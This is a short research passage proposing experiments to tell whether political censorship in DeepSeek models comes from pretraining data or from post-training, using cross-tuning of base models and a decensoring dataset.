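*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes another design, cross-tuning, in which researchers fine-tune each of two pretrained models on the dataset originally used for the other. They then check whether 32 cognitive biases follow the pretrained model or the dataset. DeepSeek has not released its post-training data, but researchers could substitute R1's own answers to political questions and train both DeepSeek-V3-Base and a Llama base model on them. If censorship spread to new topics much further in DeepSeek's model, its pretraining probably made the spread easier. Naseh and colleagues have already seen censorship spread to new topics this way, but only in a model that Alibaba had pretrained.

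Researchers could also use a decensoring dataset to find which facts the developer filtered out of the pretraining text. They would train the base model and the assistant on the same factual answers, then test both on topics those answers don't cover. If the base model states a fact and the assistant does not, post-training is suppressing it. If both fail after several kinds of training, while an American model of similar size succeeds, the fact was probably missing from the pretraining text, and a developer would have to teach it to the model.
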